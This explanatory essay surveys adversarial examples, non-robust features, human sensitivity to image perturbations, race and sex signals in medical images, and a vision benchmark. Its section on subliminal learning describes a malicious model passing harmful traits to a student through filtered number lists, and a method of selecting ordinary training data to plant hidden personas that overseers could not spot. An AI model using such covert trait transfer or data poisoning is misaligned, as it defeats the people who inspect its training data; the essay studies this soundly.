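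These definitions depend on which changes count as small, and researchers count a change as small if people would barely notice it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon. Ordinary training selects features by how well they predict labels, whether or not people can see them, so it doesn't favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

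### A training set in which every label looks wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as birds, cats and ships. They first trained a classifier normally. Then they chose a new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and replaced the true label with the new one. The largest change they allowed, if spread evenly, would shift each number in the picture by about two brightness steps.

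In one version, the new class was always the next on the list, so every picture of a bird was labeled "cat" and every picture of a cat was labeled "deer". To a person, all the labels were wrong. In another version, the new class was random, so about one label in ten was right by chance.

They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. In the first version, a network that had learned from what people see would call every bird a cat and score close to zero. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks, the network would have learned nothing relevant to real photographs. The table gives the results, including those for a second set of larger photographs, taken from ImageNet and grouped into nine kinds of animal.

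| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | Nine kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels drawn at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its classes are equally common, so guessing would score 10%. In the other set, 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories are dog breeds. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

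The only helpful link between the altered birds and the label "cat" was the small alteration. The new network could then recognise cats in unaltered photographs, so ordinary pictures of cats must contain something like the alteration. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes are not always arbitrary. The random version leaves a little doubt, because the alterations may also have added faint traces of visible cat features. In the fixed-list version, the visible features pointed firmly to the wrong class, and the network still did far better than chance.

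### Taking the non-robust features out

If non-robust features make classifiers vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this too. They first produced a robust classifier by adversarial training, which means altering pictures at every training step to fool the network and training it to label them correctly. Then, for each training picture, they took a different picture at random and changed it until the robust classifier's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the changed picture the training picture's label. It should contain the features that the robust classifier uses, while anything left over from the random picture is unrelated to the label.

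They trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures without any attacks. As a control, they made a matching set using a standard classifier instead of the robust one. They tested all four networks below on the same original pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set, first without attacks and then under attacks of two sizes.

| Network | No attack | Small attack | Attack twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
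| Standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training on robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training on the control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third and fourth networks differ only in their training pictures, yet the third gets almost half of the attacked pictures right and the fourth almost none. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. But the third network is far less robust than the second, and its advantage over the fourth shrinks quickly as attacks get stronger. Crawford and colleagues measured an attack's strength by the most it could change each number in a picture. Their network trained on robustified pictures scored 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255. They found that non-robust features had reappeared in the network, even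 though its training pictures came from a robust one.

The features may also be less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise too, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained a network on altered pictures with random labels, so it should have learned only non-robust features. Then they tested it on robustified pictures, in which only the features of a robust classifier should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would have scored about 10%. It scored about 21% to 23% on all four CIFAR-10 test sets made with robust classifiers of different strengths, but only 11% to 14% with the stricter fixed relabelling. So the two kinds of feature overlap somewhat, though the overlap explains only a modest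 part of what the networks learned. Where they overlap, the model uses details of the same parts that people see, but weights them differently than people would.

### Do the features help with anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to the idea that adversarial examples are real features. A pattern can predict labels without being informative in any deeper sense. If somebody stamps a small square on every training picture of a cat, a network will learn that the square means "cat", though it has nothing to do with cats. Li and colleagues suggest that a real feature should be useful under many kinds of training, as natural images are.

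They therefore tried four training methods. One was ordinary training from labels, which Ilyas and colleagues had used. The other three learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of one picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove noise. They trained networks by each method on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features. To see what each network had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal description of each picture. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

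For CIFAR-10, this worst ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The two kinds of feature had looked almost equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823, when Ilyas and colleagues considered only training from labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the worst ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one method of training.

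This seriously limits what the mislabelled pictures can prove. Non-robust features don't define what a cat is, and not every good learner would find them. But the result does not show that they are imaginary, because a network that had learned little else still identified real cats. Whether a real feature must help with filling in patches as well as naming animals is partly a matter of definition, but a shortcut that works on new photographs is still informative to someone who only wants to name animals.

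### Quirks of a single network

Crawford and colleagues raise a different objection, that adversarial examples do not all have the same cause. Some use features of the data. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit accidents in a particular trained network.

To tell the two apart, they train four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. If an alteration uses a feature of the data, the new networks should have learned that feature too, so the alteration should also change their outputs. If it exploits an accident, their outputs should hardly change. This assumes that the networks learn the same features. Earlier work supports that assumption for networks of this design, but it may not hold for others.

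To check the distinction, Crawford and colleagues altered test pictures in two ways. Ordinary attacks only had to make the first network give a chosen wrong label, while the other attacks also had to leave the copies' answers unchanged. The researchers then applied the random transformations used in the network's training (mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and colour changes) to the altered pictures. A network learns to ignore these transformations, so a feature of the data should survive them.

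| | Ordinary attack | Attack that does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong label before the transformations | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Chosen wrong label after them | 95.1% | 3.9% |
| Correct label after them | 4.5% | 85.7% |

About 95% of the ordinary cases kept the wrong label, while about 86% of the others went back to the right one. Networks trained on the pictures that did not transfer scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed list, about the same as guessing.

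Bugs are most common among weak attacks. When no number could move by more than 1/255, 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the copies, by the most generous of three cut-offs. At 3/255 the figure was 40%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. It seems to take a smaller change to find a bug than to reverse a feature, but an attacker allowed larger changes generally ends up using features. Crawford and colleagues also found that a training method designed to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its own filters removed many of the bugs but did not increase the size of the change needed to reverse a feature. If both weaknesses had the same cause, we would expect a remedy for one to help with the other.

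Both readings are therefore right about some cases. An accident that disappears when someone mirrors the picture is a defect, and a person who ignores it misses nothing. If a feature transfers to the copies and works on new photographs, the model and people are using different features. Even then, the model has not necessarily learned anything about the animal that people could not. People in these experiments can already see the cat, and the non-robust feature is another way to identify it.

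### Are people affected by the same changes?

All of this assumes that people do not respond to the alterations. Researchers have tested this, and the results depend heavily on the task they gave people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white squares. The viewers chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The researchers had altered the pictures to mislead ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They allowed changes of 32 brightness steps, which people can see.

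Any visible pattern might cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so the experiment included two controls. One used the same pattern turned upside down, which affected fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks not used to make the alterations. The other control offered no correct answer. Viewers might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the attack's target label more often than chance. When a correct answer was available, they also made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the upside-down one.

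*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), gives the size of that last effect. In the first experiment, the alterations raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This experiment has the same design and the same number of people in each group as the 2018 study, so it is probably the same data and not a second confirmation. People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. In an untimed version of the cat-and-dog task, the error rate was 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the control, but some of this difference may be because the pattern covered important parts of the animal.

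Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for subtler effects. They showed people two versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment the picture was of a cat, and the researchers altered one version to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. Sharpening or blurring could have explained a preference in that experiment. A second experiment used pictures of other things, and compared a version altered towards "cat" with a version given the mirror image of that alteration. In a third, they altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked about each in turn. A viewer who just preferred the cleaner picture would give the same answer to both questions.

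About 390 people took part in each experiment. Averaged over all sizes of change, they chose the version the networks favoured about 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and about 6 points more often in the others. With changes of only two steps, people in the third experiment chose in line with the alteration on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the alterations did so on 85.3%. When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few errors, even at 16 steps.

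People do perceive these alterations by the weak standard of beating chance, so the alterations belong in the cell for signals that both perceivers detect. But their influence on people's judgments was slight. A change of two brightness steps could make a cat photograph seem slightly more truck-like than its twin, but nobody in these experiments mistook the cat for a truck because of it.

Attackers can calculate the most harmful change for a network but not for a brain, so comparing the two also needs care. Elsayed and colleagues note that people without a time limit might be highly vulnerable to some other alteration that nobody knows how to find. The 85.3% is a fairer comparison than most, since that network was also attacked indirectly. People's attention also wanders, which pulls their scores towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a study that came closer to attacking a brain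 directly. Researchers trained a network to match the responses of face-sensitive neurons in monkeys, then used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, though the changes were not subtle. Optimising a model's outputs against human judges raises the same concern, that people may have weaknesses an optimiser could exploit.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture. Most of the pictures in their eight experiments had visible patterns. Many were abstract designs that a network had confidently labelled as objects, rather than altered photographs. In the first experiment, people saw 48 such designs, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another design. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels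 were available for each design, 88% of the participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

That last figure is easy to misread because matching the network on two designs out of 48 was enough to count as agreeing. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed this out after reanalysing the data. The average person matched the network on about 10% of designs, compared with 2% by guessing, and none of the 335 people who chose from all 48 labels matched it on half the designs. A few designs accounted for much of the agreement, including one that simply looked like a chain-link fence.

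In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues also showed people a design containing a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled a volcano. They offered that label alongside three others that fit an orange curve too: lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten designs with similarly plausible alternatives, people chose the network's label only 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with 999 others to choose from. People seem to have used colour and outline to rule out bad answers, which is reasonable but not the same as recognising the labelled object.

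Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection by distinguishing between looking like something and looking as if it really is that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. The output of classifiers of this kind can't show the difference, because they must divide all of their probability among a fixed list of labels. Some apparently absurd answers may reflect that restriction more than what the network detected in the image. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could find a gibbon in the panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from.

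Experiments on hearing also suggest that how much people seem to perceive depends on the task. In earlier work, nobody could transcribe distorted speech clips like the ones Lepori and Firestone used. But when their listeners had two options to choose from, they picked out the distorted clip containing English 70.6% of the time and solved 64.6% of the spoken sums. When asked for the last word of a phrase, listeners who played the clip only once, before seeing the two possible words, were still right 69.8% of the time.

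These scores are hard to compare because the score expected from guessing differs between them. A rough correction is to assume that people know the answer in some share of trials and guess in the rest. For example, people who know 4% of the answers and guess between two options on the rest will score 52% on average. The last column gives the estimated share of trials in which people know the answer.

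| Task | Score | Chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one (Zhou and Firestone) | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's label among all 48 (Zhou and Firestone's data) | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Network's label among tempting ones (Dujmović and colleagues) | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Picture altered by two steps (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| The same task for a network | 85.3% | 50% | 71% |
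| Which clip is English (Lepori and Firestone) | 70.6% | 50% | 41% |
| Spoken sums (Lepori and Firestone) | 64.6% | 50% | 29% |

People in these studies probably had vague impressions more often than certain knowledge, so the last column is only a common scale. It does show that we can conclude little from the phrase "above chance". The speech results suggest that people understood a good deal that they could not write down. For the faintest changes to photographs, the difference between people and networks remains very large.

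### Artefacts or knowledge?

Should we trust a pattern that a network reliably uses but people cannot make out? Buckner argues that such a pattern could be an artefact, a third possibility besides signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph is not random, since we can use it to work out where the sun was. But its shape depends on the lens as well as the scene, and anyone who took it for an object in the sky would be mistaken. Non-robust features might likewise be useful for prediction but partly a product of how networks process images.

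The patterns that models respond to in adversarial examples might also be real features that our senses cannot detect. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor, so feathers that look dull to us may look striking to them, and that contrast may matter when a bird chooses a mate. A biologist who dismissed the contrast because people could not see it would miss the explanation for the bird's choice.

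Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it, then every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so why do we expect the next one to be green? W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense served our ancestors well. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust our own categories, but does not show that no others would work. A network may have found others that also carry over to new cases. Buckner speculates that something similar could explain how AI systems predict protein shapes better than methods that are easier to understand.

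Buckner proposes several ways to investigate a pattern that a model detects. Researchers can look for its cause, as they did in tracing a checkerboard texture in generated images to one setting in the generating network. They can check whether the pattern still appears when they use different methods, which he calls triangulation. They can also test whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. For example, Buckner once got migraines while cycling through a certain forest, where flickering sunlight made a jagged shape appear in his vision. The shape perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

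Later experiments provide some evidence by comparing models trained in different ways. Non-robust features persist when the random starting values change, and often when the network design changes. They mostly disappear when the training method changes, which makes them look more like artifacts of training than real features of the things photographed. This is not conclusive, because a method that learns without labels may miss a faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs, even if the pattern is real. Editing photographs can't test whether a pattern is real by acting on it, because an edit changes only the image and not the animal, even when it removes something as real as a cat's ears.

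Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on what we want it for. A filmmaker, for example, may add lens flares on purpose. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs can safely rely on a non-robust feature, artefact or not, as long as the feature works on new photographs. Relying on one is unsafe when the classifier screens uploads from people who want to get past it, because they will look for the features that are easiest to reverse.

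### How robust are recent models?

Crawford and colleagues found in 2026 that ordinary training still produces very fragile classifiers. They trained a network of an established design on CIFAR-10, and it classified 94.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it classified only 0.7% correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 61.6% but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.8%. When the attacker could change each value by up to 16/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%.

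These are small networks with ten possible answers, so we cannot infer from them how often an attack would succeed against a current multimodal model. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks become more robust to attack as their training sets grow, and when they learn several tasks at once. Both effects would make the larger models harder to attack, but neither implies that such a model is as hard to mislead as a person with time to look.

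The two networks in the 2026 study have the same design and training pictures, but neither is better on both ordinary and attacked pictures. The standard network is the better choice if only ordinary photographs are expected, because it makes about half as many errors on them. If more than about 9% of the pictures are attacks at 8/255, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall.

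## What can models read in ordinary data that people cannot?

Unaltered pictures can contain information that models use and people do not. The best-studied example is race in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the journal version of *Reading Race*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained and tested ordinary classifiers to identify patients' race on nine datasets. Three held chest X-rays from a total of about 209,000 patients, three held chest CT scans, and the others held mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. One hospital's practices cannot explain the chest X-ray results, because classifiers trained on one set of chest X-rays scored at least 0.91 on the others.

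For human performance, Gichoya and colleagues relied on a belief among radiologists that identifying a patient's race from medical images is almost impossible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 chest X-rays. They judged sex fairly well, age much less well, and race barely better than chance. The researchers also took a model built to find diseases, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its internal description of each image. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

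The study deliberately gave the radiologists no practice at the task, while the simple classifier had learned from labelled examples. So we know that radiologists do not learn to recognise race from their ordinary work, but we don't know how well they could recognise it after a few weeks of practice with feedback.

### Ruling out the obvious explanations

The classifiers might have been detecting something else that differs between racial groups, such as body build or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by trying to predict race from such facts without the image.

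| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

Although BMI is a weak predictor, a patient's build could still matter, because an X-ray shows it in much more detail than BMI does. But the image classifiers also scored 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar BMIs, and about 0.94 on X-rays that showed no disease. However, a classifier trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. This may be because disease contributes something, or because balancing the set left too few images to learn from.

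The researchers damaged the images to find out where the information lay. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Classifiers trained on these pictures still did well. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, classifiers did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole.

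The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole image, as in the invented pictures of static. If so, a radiologist has no telltale mark to notice. Tests with noise and blur cannot show whether a tiny deliberate change could reverse the signal, as it can with a non-robust feature.

### In the body or in the imaging?

An X-ray image depends on the machine, its settings and the technician's choices as well as the patient's body. If hospitals tend to image Black and white patients differently, a classifier could predict race from how the image was taken.

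Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical choices in taking and processing an x-ray, such as whether the beam enters through the patient's back or front, affect classifiers that predict race from the image. Correcting for these differences, without using any information about race, also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

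But the view alone cannot account for much. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) examines chest X-rays in which the beam entered through the back in 31.1% of Black patients' images and 24.1% of white patients' images. Guessing "Black" whenever the beam entered through the back and "white" otherwise would give an AUC of (1 + 0.311 − 0.241)/2, or about 0.54.

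Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of almost 300,000 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each of 255 levels of grey, discarding the image's structure. The best program using these percentages identified self-reported race with an AUC of 0.77. This is compatible with either explanation, since the mix of greys depends on the machine's settings and also, as Burns and colleagues point out, on the patient's build.

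In their other, more informative experiment, they trained networks on full images from a single model of scanner, with the voltage fixed and the exposure within a narrow range. The AUC for race was 0.99, the same as without the restrictions. Differences between scanners and their settings therefore cannot be the main source of the signal, at least at the hospital that supplied these images. Networks of the same kind put only about 48% of patients in the right BMI category, so the race networks probably did not rely on body mass either.

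*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* collected human descriptions of how images differed as a model became more confident that a patient was Black. The bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs were smaller. A panel linked the more prominent bones to higher bone density, but cautioned that unequal diagnosis of lung disease and other social differences may confound such findings. The position of the collarbones also depends on posture and the angle of the beam, so a cue that looks anatomical may come partly from how the X-ray was taken. Bone cannot be the only cue, because when Gichoya and colleagues cut off the brightest part of the grey scale, where bone appears, the model still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95, although some traces of bone may have remained.

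A bodily explanation also has to account for results from other countries. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on American chest X-rays to recognise sex and age worked well abroad, but that the race classifiers did not, predicting proportions far from those in national censuses. A census is a rough check, because hospital patients are not a random sample of a country. Still, we might expect this result if race is a social category. An American racial label groups people with particular ancestries, living conditions and hospitals, and the same label need not pick out the same kinds of bodies elsewhere.

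So the signal probably comes from both imaging choices and the body. Imaging choices influence the classifiers, but the classifiers perform too well without the known differences for those to be the full explanation. Nobody has yet produced a list of bodily features that matches the classifiers' performance.

### Does a diagnostic model use the signal?

Banerjee and colleagues warned in their 2021 preprint that radiologists could not notice a model misusing the signal of patients' race in medical images. The journal version describes the problem more generally as "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". It recommends auditing models by race, sex and age, and recording patients' race in image datasets to make such audits possible.

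A model that can be trained to identify race may not use race when it looks for pneumonia. Researchers usually begin with the same test of a frozen model that Yang and colleagues used. The preprint reports an AUC of 0.86 on this test. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) obtained only 0.64 on images from the dataset used in training and 0.62 on images from another hospital. They used only frontal views and randomly varied the training images, two steps that earlier work had recommended for reducing bias. They also cite a study in which disease models held about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. Some of the racial information researchers recover may therefore be a by-product of describing images in detail.

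Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove the signal by processing the images first. Cropping each picture to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 at the other hospital and hardly affected diagnosis there (0.742 before, 0.738 after). Masking everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57 but reduced diagnostic performance more, to 0.696. Neither method made much difference on images from the original dataset. Sutariya and Petersen say cropping can be an "effective" strategy, which seems too strong for a reduction of 0.03 in one of two tests.

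*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) comes closer to testing whether a model uses race. It describes more than 120 versions of a model that detects enlarged hearts, trained to hold different amounts of information about race. The versions that held more tended to treat Black and white patients less equally, with a correlation of 0.47. The test requires records of patients' race, but nobody has to see race in an X-ray.

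### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists have examined the back of the living eye since the mid-nineteenth century without noticing that it differs between men and women. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million photographs could predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with a tenth as many photographs and a commercial tool that requires no programming. They trained their model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large research project whose volunteers are mostly healthy, and also tested it on photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London that uses a different camera.

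| Photographs tested | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, clear enough to grade | 1,287 | 86.5% |
| UK Biobank, too poor to grade | 714 | 77.0% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The model scored 86.5% on its home data and 78.6% at another hospital. The last two rows show that nearly all of the loss came from patients with disease at the fovea. For other patients, the model did about as well as on its home data. A buyer would not know about this weakness from the 86.5% alone, and might blame the camera after seeing only the 78.6%.

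The weakness probably lies in what the model learned and not in the diseased eyes. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that networks trained on eyes damaged by diabetes can recognise sex in such eyes. Specialists had rejected the photographs in the second row of the table because they could not see the main structures of the eye properly, but the model still got more than three quarters of them right.

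### Can people learn what the model sees?

People may fail to see a signal only because nobody has pointed it out. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what distinguishes male from female retinas and then teach it to people.

The researchers first trained a neural network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. To look for ideas, they used one tool that highlights the regions that most affect the model's answer and another that changes a photograph to make the model more confident that the eye is male or female. The "male" versions gained thick structures resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Because such pictures can be interpreted in many ways, the researchers turned their impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held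 up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400 after allowing for the number of tests. In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

These differences are real but small. The strongest of the five cues is the number of junctions, which averaged 349 in male eyes and 333 in female eyes, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group. If the counts follow bell curves, guessing that the eye with more junctions in a male and female pair is the male one would be right only about 58% of the time.

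The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one male and one female eye side by side and tried to pick the male one. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again.

| | Before training | During practice | After training |
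|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups went from guessing to clearly better than chance within 15 minutes, and the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that was thought to take long experience. Novices quickly matched the professionals once researchers had identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, which suggests that finding the cue may be harder than using it.

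The ophthalmologists roughly matched the network they learned from. They scored 65.9% on pairs of eyes, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.659, while the network had an AUC of 0.658 on one set of test photographs and 0.728 on another. But it was a weak network trained on little data. The best networks reach 0.97, and there is no sign that people can do as well.

The experiment has other limits. Everybody received both the explanation and the practice, so we cannot tell which of them helped. Scores dropped by about eight points among the ophthalmologists and by 14 among the novices from the practice trials to the final test, which gave no feedback. Nobody checked whether the skill lasted until the following week. The task was also easier than what a clinic would need, because participants chose between two eyes instead of judging one alone.

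More recent evidence is mixed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. This is the most impressive case of such teaching so far, but it involved only four players and concerns strategy, not perception. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (March 2026) still describes the retinal features behind the best predictions as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

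Whether a signal is imperceptible therefore depends on who is looking and when. If it consists of a few visible differences, people can learn to read it in an afternoon. A signal made up of thousands of faint differences, each almost worthless alone, may remain readable only by the model, because a person cannot weigh them all at once even with a complete list. Retinal images seem to contain both kinds. The signal for race in X-rays looks more like the second, although nobody seems to have tried teaching radiologists the cues about bones and collarbones.

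### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Text can carry hidden information too. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers in the required format, then trained a "student", a second copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary model showed no such change.

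The trait can also be harmful. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that earlier training had made malicious. The student still gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the two models being related. It generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why that might be. Suppose that both models start with the same adjustable numbers and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount a. For any given input, let J be the table that records how much each output responds to each adjustable number. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja. One small step of training the student to copy them changes its own numbers by

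s = ηJᵀJa,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

a · s = η‖Ja‖²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input at all, including lists of numbers, therefore pulls the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, but never pushes it away. If the two models start from different numbers, they no longer share the same J and the guarantee is gone.

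The calculation assumes that the student copies the teacher's full set of probabilities, but in the owl experiment the student saw only the numbers the teacher had chosen. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect in that case to a small share of positions in the lists, where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Leaving these positions out of training removed most of the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually did the same. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to select examples from ordinary training data so that models pick up a preference or a persona that no single example reveals. The selected examples worked on models with different designs, which suggests that the models do not always need to be related.

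The number lists give the student a preference for owls only by changing it during training, a little at a time over thousands of examples, and their effect depends on how the student was built. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt without training it on them, the model did not acquire the preference. Models asked to detect the trait also failed. The student therefore does not perceive anything in the lists in the sense used for X-rays, where a race classifier can look at one new image and report an answer that we can check against the patient's record. The lists contain a statistical trace of the teacher, but even an overseer with perfect eyesight would gain nothing by reading them more carefully.

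## What do people see that models still miss?

The signals in X-rays and retinas come from pictures that few people can interpret, but models also fail on pictures that almost anyone can interpret. HumanSightBench, which Su and colleagues released in November 2026, has 2,876 questions about such pictures. Besides the counting questions already mentioned, it tests 20 other abilities, from reading charts to following lines. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the whole set in at least one of three tries.

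Counting the best of three tries favours the models. A model that gets a question right a third of the time will get it right at least once in three tries about 70% of the time. The three adults who checked each question had one try each, and all three had to be right.

### How a question gets in

Su and colleagues set five conditions, which they call gates. The question must be clear, so that people don't give different counts because they disagree about whether to include half-hidden objects. It must have only one correct answer, and the picture alone must justify that answer, which excludes questions that depend on specialist knowledge. The three adults must each find the answer within 60 seconds. Finally, nobody should be able to work out the answer from the wording alone.

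The human record is slightly less than perfect. A question that one adult got wrong by a slip could stay in the test if another review found nothing wrong with the question. In one published example, the task is to count the rings that match the colour of a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Anyone counting them one at a time would need to count nearly two a second to finish within the time limit, so either the rings fall into convenient groups or the question is harder than the rules allow.

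Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already found easy, so the scores show that gaps exist but not how common they are in daily use. If there had been 30,000 candidate questions and GPT-6 Astra could answer all those removed, it would have scored about 97% on the full set. With 4,000 candidates, it would have scored about 75%. Su and colleagues do not give the number removed, so the published 65.6% fits either case. They also do not name the models that did the screening. If some of the eight were among them, the questions those models found easiest were removed, and they may rank too low.

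### The leader changes with the ability

The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the models solved.

| Ability (number of questions) | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (131) | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 13.0 |
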